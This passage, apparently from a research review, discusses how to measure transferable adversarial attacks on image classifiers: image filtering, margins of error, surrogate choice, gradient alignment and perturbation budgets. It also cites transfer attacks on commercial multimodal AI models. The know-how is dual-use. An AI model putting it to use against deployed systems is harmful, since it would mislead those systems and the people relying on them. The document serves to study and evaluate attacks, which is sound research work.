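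Wang and colleagues used a looser version of the same rule for the 500 images in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. The images only have to suit the systems being compared, so the set can keep some that a benchmark for all models would drop.

One of their own comparisons may show how easily ordinary errors can again be counted as successful attacks. It tests purifiers, programs that clean up an image before it reaches the classifier. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered images is 100% without a purifier, as the rule requires, but falls to between 87.0% and 97.8% with one. With a purifier called DiffPure, for instance, the classifier gets 4.8% of unaltered images wrong, while an ordinary PGD attack has a success rate of 6.0%. If both figures come from the same 500 images, most of PGD's apparent successes there are errors that the purifier alone caused.

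### Easy images and hard images

Even after a filter removes the ordinary errors, the remaining images differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. Ozbulak and colleagues' seven models form 42 ordered pairs of surrogate and target, so each image can transfer between 0 and 42 times for a given attack. An average of 21 could mean that every image transfers in half of the pairs, or that half the images always transfer and the rest never do. The average transfer rate is 50% either way, but in the second case an attacker who can recognise the easy images will nearly always succeed.

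To find out which images were easy to misclassify, Ozbulak and colleagues added random noise to the 19,025 images or changed their contrast, without using an attack and within an L-infinity limit of 38. This was enough to make at least one of the seven models wrong on 9,615 images, about half, which the researchers called fragile. In real attacks, the altered versions of fragile images transferred much more often than those of the other images. A success on a fragile image is weak evidence that the attack found something the source and target models have in common, since random noise might also have fooled the target. However, the limit of 38 is more than twice the usual 16, so the fragile share would presumably be smaller in most transfer experiments.

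Hard images also tend to stay hard when the attack changes. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) measured how large a perturbation each image needed to fool the target. If one attack needed a large perturbation for a particular combination of image, surrogate and target, other attacks usually did too. The best surrogate, however, depended on the image. Typically one surrogate did clearly better than the others overall, but it was the best for only about 60% of images.

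Mamede and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. Their averages of 7.21% and 19.52% are for an attacker who picks a surrogate without knowing which will work. They also calculated that an attacker who could use the best surrogate and the better of the two attacks for each image would have a mean success rate of 64.48%, even without surrogates that had the target's network design or its full set of training fakes. A real attacker wouldn't know the best choice in advance, so this is an upper bound for that collection of detectors, but it shows that a low average doesn't mean most images are safe.

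Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK*. They criticize evaluations for usually relying on success rates and ignoring how success varies across examples and tasks. They also point out that almost every attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time against ordinary models with a generous budget, so the rates can't show which attack is better. Halving the budget to 8 brought some attacks below 60%. Against a target with adversarial training, the best and worst attacks were as much as 30 points apart. They therefore recommend including harder tests, such as targeted attacks and smaller budgets.

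The choice of images can also hide differences between attacks. If a sample consists mostly of images that every attack can transfer, or mostly of images that none can, the attacks will all have similar transfer rates, high in the first case and low in the second. Only images that some attacks can transfer and others can't separate the attacks, and an average transfer rate doesn't show how many of these the sample contained.

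### How much 1,000 images can show

Most of these experiments use a random sample of images, and another sample would give slightly different rates. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images, the usual measure of the uncertainty is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. AB-FGSM's images from Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 55.2% of the time. With 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.57 points and the margin is about 3.1 points either way. For MI-FGSM's 51.4%, the standard error is 1.58 points and the margin is again about 3.1.

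The difference between two rates is less certain than either rate alone. If the two attacks had used separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{1.57^2 + 1.58^2} \approx 2.23 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% margin about 4.4 points. AB-FGSM's lead is 3.8 points, which is inside the margin. Two equally good attacks would differ by at least that much about 9% of the time. I-FGSM's deficit of more than 30 points is far outside the margin.

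AB-FGSM also leads MI-FGSM by 5.2 points on two of the other targets, Inception-ResNet v2 and the adversarially trained Inception v3. Both leads are outside the margin, so they give some support for AB-FGSM. The support would be stronger if each target had been tested on its own sample of images, because a sample that happens to favor one attack could raise its score on several targets at once.

The calculation above treats the samples as separate, but both attacks altered the same photographs. A paired test accounts for this by using only the images on which one attack succeeded and the other failed. On Inception v4, AB-FGSM succeeded on 38 more images than MI-FGSM. If the two attacks were equally good, the standard error of that difference would be about the square root of the number of images on which only one attack succeeded.

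Suppose exactly one of the two attacks succeeded on each of 100 images, AB-FGSM on 69 and MI-FGSM on 31. The standard error of the difference would be 10 images, so AB-FGSM's lead of 38 would be very strong evidence. If there were 400 such images, split 219 to 181, the lead would still be 38, but the standard error would be 20 and the result would fall just short of the 95% threshold. The lead reaches that threshold only if there are no more than about 375 such images, and the published percentages are consistent with any number from 38 to 934.

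If success with one attack had nothing to do with success with the other, their results would differ on about 500 images. The evidence that hard images stay hard suggests a much smaller number, so AB-FGSM's lead on this target may well be real. Settling the question requires a list of which images fooled the target with each attack. Ozbulak and colleagues released statistics for every image they tested, and Mamede and colleagues released 240,000 altered images, so others can run paired tests.

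More images reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. For rates near 50%, the 95% margins in percentage points are:

| Number of images | One rate | Difference between two rates, separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

With TA-Bench's 5,000 images, one can therefore detect differences less than half as large as with 1,000. Even so, its three best combinations of methods left the targets with average accuracies of 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%, a gap that Li and colleagues sensibly call marginal. In Kurakin and colleagues' unfiltered results, the 1-point gap between FGSM and the basic iterative method is also far too small to distinguish the two methods with 1,000 images.

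Filtering makes the sample smaller, which tends to widen the margin of error. In the invented case, attack A's transfer rate of 56% was measured on 650 images and has a margin of error of 3.8 points, while attack B's 40% was measured on all 1,000 and has a margin of 3.0. Readers can't calculate this margin if a paper gives a transfer rate without the number of images.

Ozbulak and colleagues report that transfer success can differ by up to 12.5% between random draws of 1,000 images. That is nearly three times the margin of error for the difference between two samples of that size, so it must be an extreme case. Still, it is a good reason not to compare a new attack's transfer rate with one from an older paper that used different images. Running both attacks on the same images takes little effort and removes most of the problem.

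These margins account only for the choice of images. The models are also a sample, and an attack that does well on four targets may do badly on a fifth. Mamede and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by leaving out each of their 60 detectors in turn, both as a surrogate and as a target, and recalculating the results. This method reveals little in a study with only six models, however many images it uses.

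## Why success on the surrogate does not predict transfer

In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, I-FGSM fooled the surrogate, Inception v3, on all 1,000 images, and FGSM fooled it on 723. On Inception v4, which neither attack had used, FGSM succeeded on 282 images and I-FGSM on 228. Someone who picked the attack with the higher generation rate would have picked the one that worked less well on Inception v4.

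Three claims support scoring generation and transfer separately: the two rates measure different things, they can rank attacks in opposite orders, and generation rates are often so close to 100% that they can't rank attacks at all. The evidence supports all three, though the opposite ranking is less general than this example suggests.

### Training and testing

Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model. Developers adjust a model's parameters until it does well on the training data, then test it on held-out data, because good results on the training data don't guarantee good results on other data. An attacker adjusts an image until it fools the surrogate, so the surrogate corresponds to the training data and the target to the held-out data.

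The generation rate shows whether the optimiser works. If an iterative attack with a budget of 16 fools an undefended surrogate on only 40% of images, something is probably wrong with the step size, the number of steps or the code. A rate of 100% rules that out. But the attacker optimised the images to fool this particular model, so whether they fool other models has to be tested on those models.

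A model overfits when it memorises its training data, so it can score perfectly on that data and badly on anything new. The usual explanation for strong attacks that transfer poorly is that their images overfit to the surrogate in the same way.

### Attacks that rank in opposite orders

Kurakin and colleagues found the ranking reversed in every pairing of their four models. These are the ranges across models, in per cent:

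| Attack | Surrogate's error on altered images | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70 | 47–59 |
| Basic iterative | 73–79 | 30–46 |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 99–100 | 9–15 |

The transfer ranges don't overlap. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods may overfit to the parameters of one network, but said they had not studied this further.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem that taking more steps reduces transfer. The least-likely-class method aims for one particular wrong label, while FGSM and the basic iterative method accept any wrong label, so its goal may explain its poor transfer just as well as its 20 steps do. The other two methods share a goal, but most of the gap between them disappears in the unfiltered rates.

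Dong and colleagues' comparison of FGSM with I-FGSM avoids both problems, because both attacks accept any wrong label and every image counts. They tested four surrogates against six targets each. FGSM fooled the surrogates on 55.3% to 72.9% of images and I-FGSM on at least 98.6%, yet FGSM fooled the target more often in 22 of the 24 pairings. In the other two, both with Inception v3 as the target, I-FGSM led by 3.1 and 5.2 points. The reversal is therefore common for these two attacks, but not universal. It also occurs outside image classification. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a study of malware detectors, reports that FGSM transferred better than PGD from a neural network to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

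### Adding momentum

If a low generation rate were the price of good transfer, attackers would have to choose between them. MI-FGSM shows that they don't. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Dong and colleagues obtained these success rates, in per cent of all images:

| Model tested | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, the surrogate | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
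| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Three adversarially trained models, average | 9.0 | 6.0 | 12.7 |

Adding momentum to I-FGSM more than doubled its success on the ordinary targets but barely changed its success on the surrogate, so comparing generation rates alone would have missed the improvement. With Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate, success on Inception v4 rose from 20.8% to 62.1%, while the generation rate fell from 99.6% to 99.5%.

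Dong and colleagues also varied the number of steps from 1 to 10. As I-FGSM took more steps, its success on the other models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. This is better evidence of overfitting than a comparison between different attacks, since the goal, the surrogate and the maximum perturbation size stayed the same.

"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" argues that models learn similar but not identical boundaries between categories, so near any image there can be small pockets that one model misclassifies and others don't. I-FGSM greedily increases the surrogate's loss at each step and can overfit by getting stuck in such a pocket, whereas momentum can carry the image past it. In support, the paper reports that MI-FGSM's successive steps pointed in more similar directions than I-FGSM's. It also notes that steadier steps give the perturbation a larger L2 norm, which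 may itself help transfer, so less overfitting may not account for the whole gain.

If I-FGSM transfers poorly because it overfits to one surrogate, attacking several at once should help, just as more training data usually reduces overfitting. Dong and colleagues attacked three ordinary models together by averaging their logits, the scores a classifier computes before it converts them to probabilities. They then tested the images on a fourth model, holding out each of the four in turn. Consistent with this explanation, I-FGSM beat FGSM on every held-out model, whereas FGSM had transferred better from a single surrogate. On Inception v3, for example, I-FGSM succeeded on 72.1% of images, FGSM on 45.7% and MI-FGSM on 87.9%.

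### Gradient alignment and surrogate complexity

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what transfer depends on when the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the input. Let $\nabla\hat\ell$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss and $\nabla\ell$ the gradient of the target's. Under an L2 budget of ε, the best perturbation against the surrogate points along the surrogate's gradient:

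$$\hat\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|_2}$$

This raises the surrogate's loss by $\epsilon\|\nabla\hat\ell\|_2$. The same perturbation changes the target's loss by

$$\Delta\ell = \hat\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell = \epsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis and colleagues call $\cos\theta$ the gradient alignment. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The other factor, $\|\nabla\ell\|_2$, is the size of the target's gradient, which reflects how vulnerable the target is to any attack.

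The size of the surrogate's gradient determines how much the attack raises the surrogate's loss, but it cancels out of the second formula. Suppose an image has two values, ε is 1 and the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4). The perturbation is then (0.6, 0.8), and it raises the surrogate's loss by 5. If the target's gradient is (4, 3), the alignment is 0.96 and the same perturbation raises the target's loss by 4.8. If the target's gradient is (4, −3), the alignment is 0 and the same perturbation doesn't raise the target's loss.

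Under an L-infinity budget, only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. Each changed value raises the target's loss if the target's gradient has the same sign there, and lowers it if the sign differs.

The straight-line formula describes a single small step. Demontis and colleagues argue that over a longer search the surrogate's complexity also matters, meaning how flexibly it can fit its training data. A complex model's loss tends to have many small peaks, which move when developers retrain the model on a different sample from the same source. An attack that stops on one of these peaks relies on a feature specific to one training run. A simpler model's loss is smoother and changes less, so an attack that works against it is more likely to work against other models.

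They tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s, training the surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits each. The classifiers included linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two categories with a flat boundary. One SVM was set to fit its training digits closely and another to stay simple. The perturbation could have an L2 norm of at most 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

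With full access to the complex SVM, the attack raised that model's error rate from 3% to 96%. Altered digits made on its twin, which had the same settings but different training digits, raised it to only 9%, while digits made on the simple SVM raised it to 28%. The simple SVM was therefore a much better surrogate for the complex SVM than the twin was, even though a white-box attack on the simple SVM itself produced an error rate of only 19%. Averaged over all twelve targets, the error rate was 12% with the complex SVM as the surrogate and 23% with the simple one.

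The contrast was much smaller for neural networks, where the complex surrogate averaged 19% and the simple one 21%. These were small networks sorting two kinds of digit, so the result is only weak evidence about ImageNet classifiers. The evidence for gradient alignment is broader. Across pairs of surrogate and target, Demontis and colleagues compared gradient alignment with the ratio of the target's error rate under the transferred attack to its error rate under a white-box attack. The correlation was 0.91 for digits and 0.69 for Android malware.

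### When nearly every attack reaches 100%

In most published comparisons, success rates on the surrogate vary too little between attacks to predict much about transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran seven attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16, and each attack fooled the model on at least 499 of the 500 images. Their average success rates on three other undefended models ranged from 6.2% for PGD to 71.9% for OPS, an attack that transforms the input image while searching for a perturbation. The generation rates in the AB-FGSM experiments were almost as uniform as the ResNet-50 results.

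Saturated scores also inflate averages that include them. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the basic ensemble attack uses four surrogates at once and fools each of them on 99.4% to 100% of images. Its success on the nine other models and defences ranges from 20.6% to 93.8%. The reported average of 66.8% includes the four surrogates. Without them the average is 52.2%, which is a better measure of how well the attack transfers.

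Generation rates stop saturating when the task is harder. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 4 fooled four adversarially trained classifiers on only 14.2% to 42.0% of images. Targeted attacks on the undefended ResNet-50 succeeded on 13.6% to 100% of images, even with a budget of 16. Generation rates differ between attacks in these tests, but they remain a poor guide to transfer. Targeted PGD produced the chosen label on ResNet-50 for 99.4% of images and never on the other three models. The MEF attack produced it for 61.8% on ResNet-50 and an average of 1.6% on the others. OPS had the highest rates on both, with 100% and 11.7%.

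### How much the surrogate matters

An attack's transfer rate depends partly on the surrogate. PGD includes nothing designed to improve transfer, but when Wang, Zheng and colleagues replaced the undefended ResNet-50 surrogate with an adversarially trained Swin-B, which has a different architecture, PGD's average success on undefended models rose from 6.2% to 78.5%. The second average includes one extra target, but the increase was similarly large on individual models such as ViT-B, where success rose from 3.0% to 71.4%. On the three targets common to both tests, plain PGD with Swin-B averaged 78.3%, more than any of the six specialised attacks achieved with ResNet-50.

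Wang, Zheng and colleagues treat this as a warning about the budget, arguing that a perturbation of 16 may damage the picture's content, which would lower any model's accuracy whether or not the models share a weakness. Their results with a budget of 4 fit that reading. PGD images made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time, and images made on the ordinary model fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time. Sharing a design isn't enough for transfer when only one of the models has been adversarially trained.

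A much larger comparison comes from Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ran nine attacks across 181 models, using both defended and undefended surrogates, with a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. To leave out the targets' ordinary errors, the table gives the average rise in their error rate, in percentage points. The defended surrogate is the one of middling robustness:

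| Images and target | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended target | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, defended target | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended target | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended target | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Attackers do better when the surrogate matches the target. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks greatly underestimated the danger to defended models because they used only undefended surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with a defended surrogate raised the defended targets' error by 17.19 points, compared with 4.61 points for the best attack with undefended surrogates.

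The ranking of the attacks also depended on the surrogate. Against the defended CIFAR-10 models, OPS ranked first of the nine attacks when the surrogates were undefended. With the defended surrogate, OPS fell to fifth, and VNI-FGSM, a refinement of NI-FGSM, rose from fourth to first. A claim that one attack transfers better than another may therefore hold only for the surrogates tested.

Fenaux and colleagues found that defended surrogates did much worse than undefended ones against undefended ImageNet models, but the hardened Swin-B did very well against such models. The difference in perturbation budgets probably explains most of this, since they allowed a perturbation of 4 and the Swin-B test allowed 16.

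Picking the most robust surrogate doesn't seem to help attacks transfer. Fenaux and colleagues took ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the least robust to the most, and used each to attack the others. For every attack, the correlation between a model's robustness and its success as a surrogate was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, correlations of that size could easily be chance, so a moderate link remains possible.

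### Whether the generation rate is worth reporting

One could argue for dropping the generation rate if it neither predicts transfer nor distinguishes between attacks. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making this argument. The paper attacks vision-language models, which match pictures with text, by altering both the picture and its caption. It prints the white-box results in grey and remarks that white-box success is not the focus of transferable attacks.

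Ren and colleagues' own results support this view. In one task, the model must find the right caption for a picture, and the attack succeeds if a caption that ranked first before the attack no longer does. An earlier attack, SA-AET, succeeded 97.08% of the time on the surrogate and 54.69% on a target called TCL. Their method, SimVLA, scored lower on the surrogate, at 94.79%, but higher on TCL, at 63.65%. For an attacker targeting TCL without access to it, SimVLA is the better choice, and its 2.29-point lower score on the surrogate doesn't matter.

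A transfer score alone can't show why an attack failed. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' targeted tests with a budget of 16, both PGD and AWT scored 0.0% on all three unseen models, but their generation rates on the surrogate were very different. PGD produced the chosen label for 99.4% of images, so its optimiser worked but the result didn't transfer. It needs a better surrogate or some way to overfit less. AWT produced the chosen label for only 13.6%, so it first needs a different loss or more steps to fool the surrogate.

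Ren and colleagues used white-box measurements to diagnose overfitting in earlier methods, which alter the text, then the image, then the text again. They suspected that the third stage caused the overfitting, so they removed it from one such method and measured the surrogate's similarity score for the altered pictures and captions, where a lower score means a stronger attack. The score rose from −0.093 to −0.083, so the attack on the surrogate became weaker, while success on the target rose from 32.39% to 35.71%. Overfitting is a plausible explanation because the attack weakened on the surrogate. If it had become stronger on both models, there would have been no reason to suspect overfitting.

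### Dividing one rate by another

Some researchers combine the rates by division. The simplest ratio, success on the target divided by success on the surrogate, favors weak attacks. An attack that fools the surrogate on 10% of images and the target on 9% would score 0.90, while MI-FGSM, which fools the surrogate on 100% and the target on 48.8%, would score 0.49.

The normalised rate that Wang, Zheng and colleagues use, nTASR, instead divides transfer success (TASR) by white-box success on the target itself ($\text{WASR}_t$):

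$$\text{nTASR} = \frac{\text{TASR}}{\text{WASR}_t}$$

The ratio compares an attack's results when the attacker has no access to the target to its results when the attacker has access. It doesn't include the surrogate's generation rate. It is close to the ratio that Demontis and colleagues compared with gradient alignment.

A high ratio can accompany a small threat. In one test, Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked systems that answer questions about pictures. All the systems used the same language model but had different visual encoders, the part that processes the image. With a budget of 4, images made on a system with a hardened encoder called FARE caused wrong answers on 11.6% of questions in a system with another hardened encoder, SimCLIP. A white-box attack on the SimCLIP system succeeded on 12.8%. The ratio is

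$$\text{nTASR} = \frac{11.6}{12.8} \approx 0.91$$

Lacking access to the target barely reduced the attacker's success, which suggests that the two encoders share a weakness. Yet the SimCLIP system still answered 88.4% of the questions correctly. PGD images made on a hardened Swin-B with a budget of 16 fooled a hardened ViT-B 54.6% of the time. White-box PGD succeeded 95.2% of the time, so the ratio of transfer to white-box success is only 0.57, but this attack did far more damage than the one on the SimCLIP system.

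The ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't strictly a share. With a budget of 16, images made on a third hardened encoder, TeCoA, succeeded against the SimCLIP system 34.8% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the white-box attack. The ratio is undefined when the white-box attack never succeeds, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues leave it out in those cases.

nTASR was proposed for comparing targets that differ in robustness, and it can mislead when used to compare attacks. With a hardened ViT-B as the surrogate, a hardened Swin-B as the target and a budget of 4, PGD fooled the target on 5.4% of images and OPS on 3.6%, or 27 and 18 images out of 500. In white-box attacks on the Swin-B, PGD succeeded on 32.4% of images and OPS on 8.4%. Dividing each attack's transfer rate by its white-box rate gives 0.17 for PGD and 0.43 for OPS, which puts OPS well ahead even though it fooled the target less often.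 OPS leads because it is a weak white-box attack on the Swin-B, and readers can see this only if the paper reports both rates beside the ratio.

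## What a limit of 16 on the 255 scale means

With a perturbation limit of 16, an attack can raise or lower each colour value by up to 16 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116, a range of about an eighth of the scale.

### Converting and clipping

Programs often store pixel values on another scale, usually from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, and the budget has to change with it. For a scale that runs from $a$ to $b$, the conversion is

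$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} = \frac{\epsilon}{255}\,(b-a)$$

A scale from −1 to 1 is two units wide, so every budget is twice as large there as on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Budget, 0 to 255 | Budget, 0 to 1 | Budget, −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 32 | 0.125 | 0.251 |

Some numbers appear in both of the right-hand columns, so it is easy to apply them to the wrong scale. A researcher who takes 0.063 from a paper that uses the 0 to 1 scale and applies it to images stored from −1 to 1 runs the attack with a budget of 8 instead of 16. If the researcher takes 0.125 from a paper that uses the −1 to 1 scale and applies it to images stored from 0 to 1, the budget is 32.

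Either mistake can change a score by more than most new methods do. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on commercial AI models that describe pictures, using open image encoders as surrogates. The attack succeeded if the model's description of the altered photograph matched a different photograph that the attacker had chosen. The average success rate across models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was 28.3% with a limit of 8, 60.0% with 16 and 80.0% with 32. Confusing the two scales could therefore cut this attack's score by more than half or raise it by a third.

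Papernot and colleagues limited perturbations of handwritten digits to 0.3, which is 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale and almost five times the usual limit for photographs. People can still read the digits because the strokes and the background start near opposite ends of the scale.

One formula covers the clipping that follows each step, both to the budget and to the 0 to 255 scale:

$$x'_i \leftarrow \min\{255,\; x_i+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; x'_i\}\}$$

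Suppose a value starts at 100 and has reached 115.2. A further step of 1.6 takes it to 116.8, and clipping returns it to 116.

How much the limit constrains an attack depends on the step size. The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues gives most untargeted attacks 10 steps of 1.6, which add up to 16, so they never exceed the limit. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, ran many attacks for 200 steps of 2 with a limit of 4. A pixel value can reach that limit in two steps, and without clipping it could cross the whole scale.

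Rounding causes a smaller error. Attacks calculate with fractions, but ordinary image files store whole numbers. If an attack raises a value by 1.6 three times and lowers it by the same amount once, the value ends 3.2 above the original, and saving the image rounds that change to 3. Rounding shifts a value by at most 0.5, which is 1/32 of a budget of 16 and 1/8 of a budget of 4.

Some programs drop the fraction instead of rounding, which can make a change exceed the limit. For example, a value that should fall from 100 to 84 may be computed as 83.9999, which becomes 83, a change of 17. Saving can also make an attack fail if the altered image only just fooled the model. For a fair comparison, either every attack's images are saved and reloaded before testing, or none are.

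### How 16 became the usual limit

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues gave every perturbation limit on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They tested white-box attacks at 2, 4, 8 and 16, and their published tables of transfer between models use 16. They had noticed that a model trained on perturbations of one size resisted only that size, so for adversarial training they drew a random size between 0 and 16 for each image.

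Dong and colleagues used 16 in their main MI-FGSM experiments the following year, and the 2017 contests they won set limits from 4 to 16. Later papers compared their attacks with MI-FGSM, which was easiest under the same limit. The AB-FGSM experiments, for example, used 16 on ImageNet. In 2026, Wang, Ge and colleagues still set their benchmark's limit at 16, citing common practice rather than a measurement of what people can see.

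### How each rate grows with the budget

On the surrogate, a much smaller budget is nearly as effective. Kurakin and colleagues' ordinary Inception v3 misclassified about 22% of the 50,000 unaltered validation images. After white-box attacks, its error rates in per cent were:

| Budget | One step towards the least likely class | Basic iterative | Iterative least-likely-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.2 | 68.6 | 76.7 |
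| 4 | 72.8 | 71.9 | 94.5 |
| 8 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 98.2 |
| 16 | 70.5 | 74.1 | 99.3 |

A limit of 2 on the 255 scale is enough to cause most of the errors. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 adds about 1 percentage point or less to the error rates under iterative attacks, and it makes the one-step attack slightly less effective.

The number of images that transfer grows much faster. Kurakin and colleagues measured it between two Inception v3 models. For each method they considered, going from 8 to 16 raised the number of images that fooled the surrogate by less than 1%, and the number that also fooled the target by more than 20%. The transfer rate therefore grew by a factor of at least

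$$\frac{1.20}{1.01} \approx 1.19$$

A transfer rate of 56% at a limit of 16 would have been at most about 47% at a limit of 8. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that an attacker without access to the target has an incentive to use larger perturbations.

The straight-line formula from Demontis and colleagues may explain why the two numbers behave differently. A transferred perturbation must be $1/\cos\theta$ times as large as a white-box perturbation to do the same damage to the target, where $\cos\theta$ is the gradient alignment. If the alignment is 0.2, the attacker needs a budget of 10 to match a white-box attack with a budget of 2. The formula applies only to small perturbations measured in L2, but it is consistent with a white-box curve that flattens early and a transfer curve that keeps climbing.

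Dong and colleagues tested a wider range of limits, from 1 to 40, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the target. As the limit increased, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM soon fooled the surrogate on every image. On ResNet-152, the success rates of FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM rose roughly linearly, fastest for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM can therefore reach a given success rate on ResNet-152 with a smaller perturbation than the other two methods.

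At large budgets, FGSM's success rate kept rising on ResNet-152 but fell on the surrogate. It fell there because FGSM takes a single step, and when that step is long, the gradient at its start no longer describes the loss at its end.

In both experiments, the iterative attacks took more steps when the budget was larger. Kurakin and colleagues used 10 steps at a budget of 8 and 20 at 16. Dong and colleagues kept the step size at 1, so the number of steps grew with the budget. The extra steps probably don't explain why transfer improved. I-FGSM transferred less well when it took more steps under a fixed budget, and FGSM, which always takes one step, also transferred better with a larger budget.

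The budget also affects the gaps between attacks. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) compares MI-FGSM with an improved version, LI-Boost-MI, at budgets from 4 to 14. LI-Boost-MI was ahead at every budget, and its lead grew with the budget. At budgets of 8, 10 and 12, it also beat MI-FGSM at 10, 12 and 14 respectively. Comparing attacks across budgets like this is useful because a lead in percentage points holds only for the budget at which it was measured.

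The transfer rate also has a ceiling, which limits how far one attack can lead another. Zheng and colleagues attacked five surrogates at once and tested the images on 31 targets, ten of which were ordinary convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet and Inception. With a budget of 16, seven existing attacks had average success rates between 95.9% and 97.1% on those ten. With a budget of 4, the same seven ranged from 54.6% to 82.9%. Six of the seven also took 200 steps at the smaller budget and 10 at the larger one, so the budget wasn't the only thing that changed. Still, the 1.2-point spread at a budget of 16 is too small to rank the seven attacks on these targets.

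Medical images provide a contrary case. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that success barely changed when the budget rose from 2 to 32. These are the ranges of the average success rates over all those budgets, in per cent:

| Type of classifier | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 93.1–94.1 | 75.5–79.0 |
| Vision transformers, a newer design | 99.5–100.0 | 91.4–92.8 |

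The paper presents this as evidence that success and perturbation size capture quite different aspects of an attack. The data don't quite establish that, because success was already high at 2 and most of its growth may have happened below the range tested. Testing a budget of 1 would help settle the question. Until then, the result is a good reason not to assume that the ImageNet curves apply to every kind of picture.

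### The move to 8 and 4

Zheng and colleagues write that research on transfer has moved quickly from a limit of 16 to 8 and even 4. They argue that 16 has become relatively easy for strong attacks, and that work on defences has long used 8. They also tested a program that detects altered images and measured its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen altered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The average AUROC was 0.86 at a limit of 4 and 0.94 at both 8 and 16, so these results give no reason to prefer 8 to 16.

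Several other studies now use the smaller limits. *RobustBlack* (2024), which tests black-box attacks on defended models, uses 4, with additional tests at 8 and 16. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also chose 4 for their main results. When they tested purifiers at 16, untargeted PGD images fooled the classifier every time, whichever purifier they used. They wanted to learn which purifiers share a weakness, and identical success rates couldn't show that.

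A budget can also be too small. Zheng and colleagues use 4 only for untargeted attacks and 16 for targeted ones. Even at 16, MI-FGSM produced the chosen label on an average of only 1.9% of images, compared with 57.1% for any wrong label. At 4, many targeted attacks would presumably have scored too close to zero to be compared.

Recent attacks on models that answer questions about pictures also tend to fail at small limits. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that targeted attacks almost never succeeded at 4 and did much better at 16, and used 8 for its main experiments. Yuan and colleagues report an average success rate of 4.0% at 4 and use 16 for their main experiments, as does *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), whose targets include GPT-5. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that success rose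 with each increase from 2 to 16 on all the models it tested, but reached only about 20% on GPT-4o and Gemini at 16. On targets this hard, a limit of 16 still leaves plenty of room for attacks to score above zero without nearing the maximum.

The move is therefore real but partial. These are the main budgets of some of the studies, on the 0 to 255 scale:

| Study | Year | Main budget |
|---|---|---|
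| Kurakin and colleagues | 2016 | 16 |
| Dong and colleagues | 2017 | 16 |
| Wang, Liu and Chang (AB-FGSM) | 2021 | 16 |
| Li and colleagues (TA-Bench) | 2023 | 8 |
| *RobustBlack* | 2024 | 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2025 | 4 untargeted, 16 targeted |
| Fenaux and colleagues | 2026 | 4 |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | 2026 | 4 |
| *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* | 2026 | 8 |
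| Wang, Ge and colleagues | 2026 | 16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 2026 | 16 |
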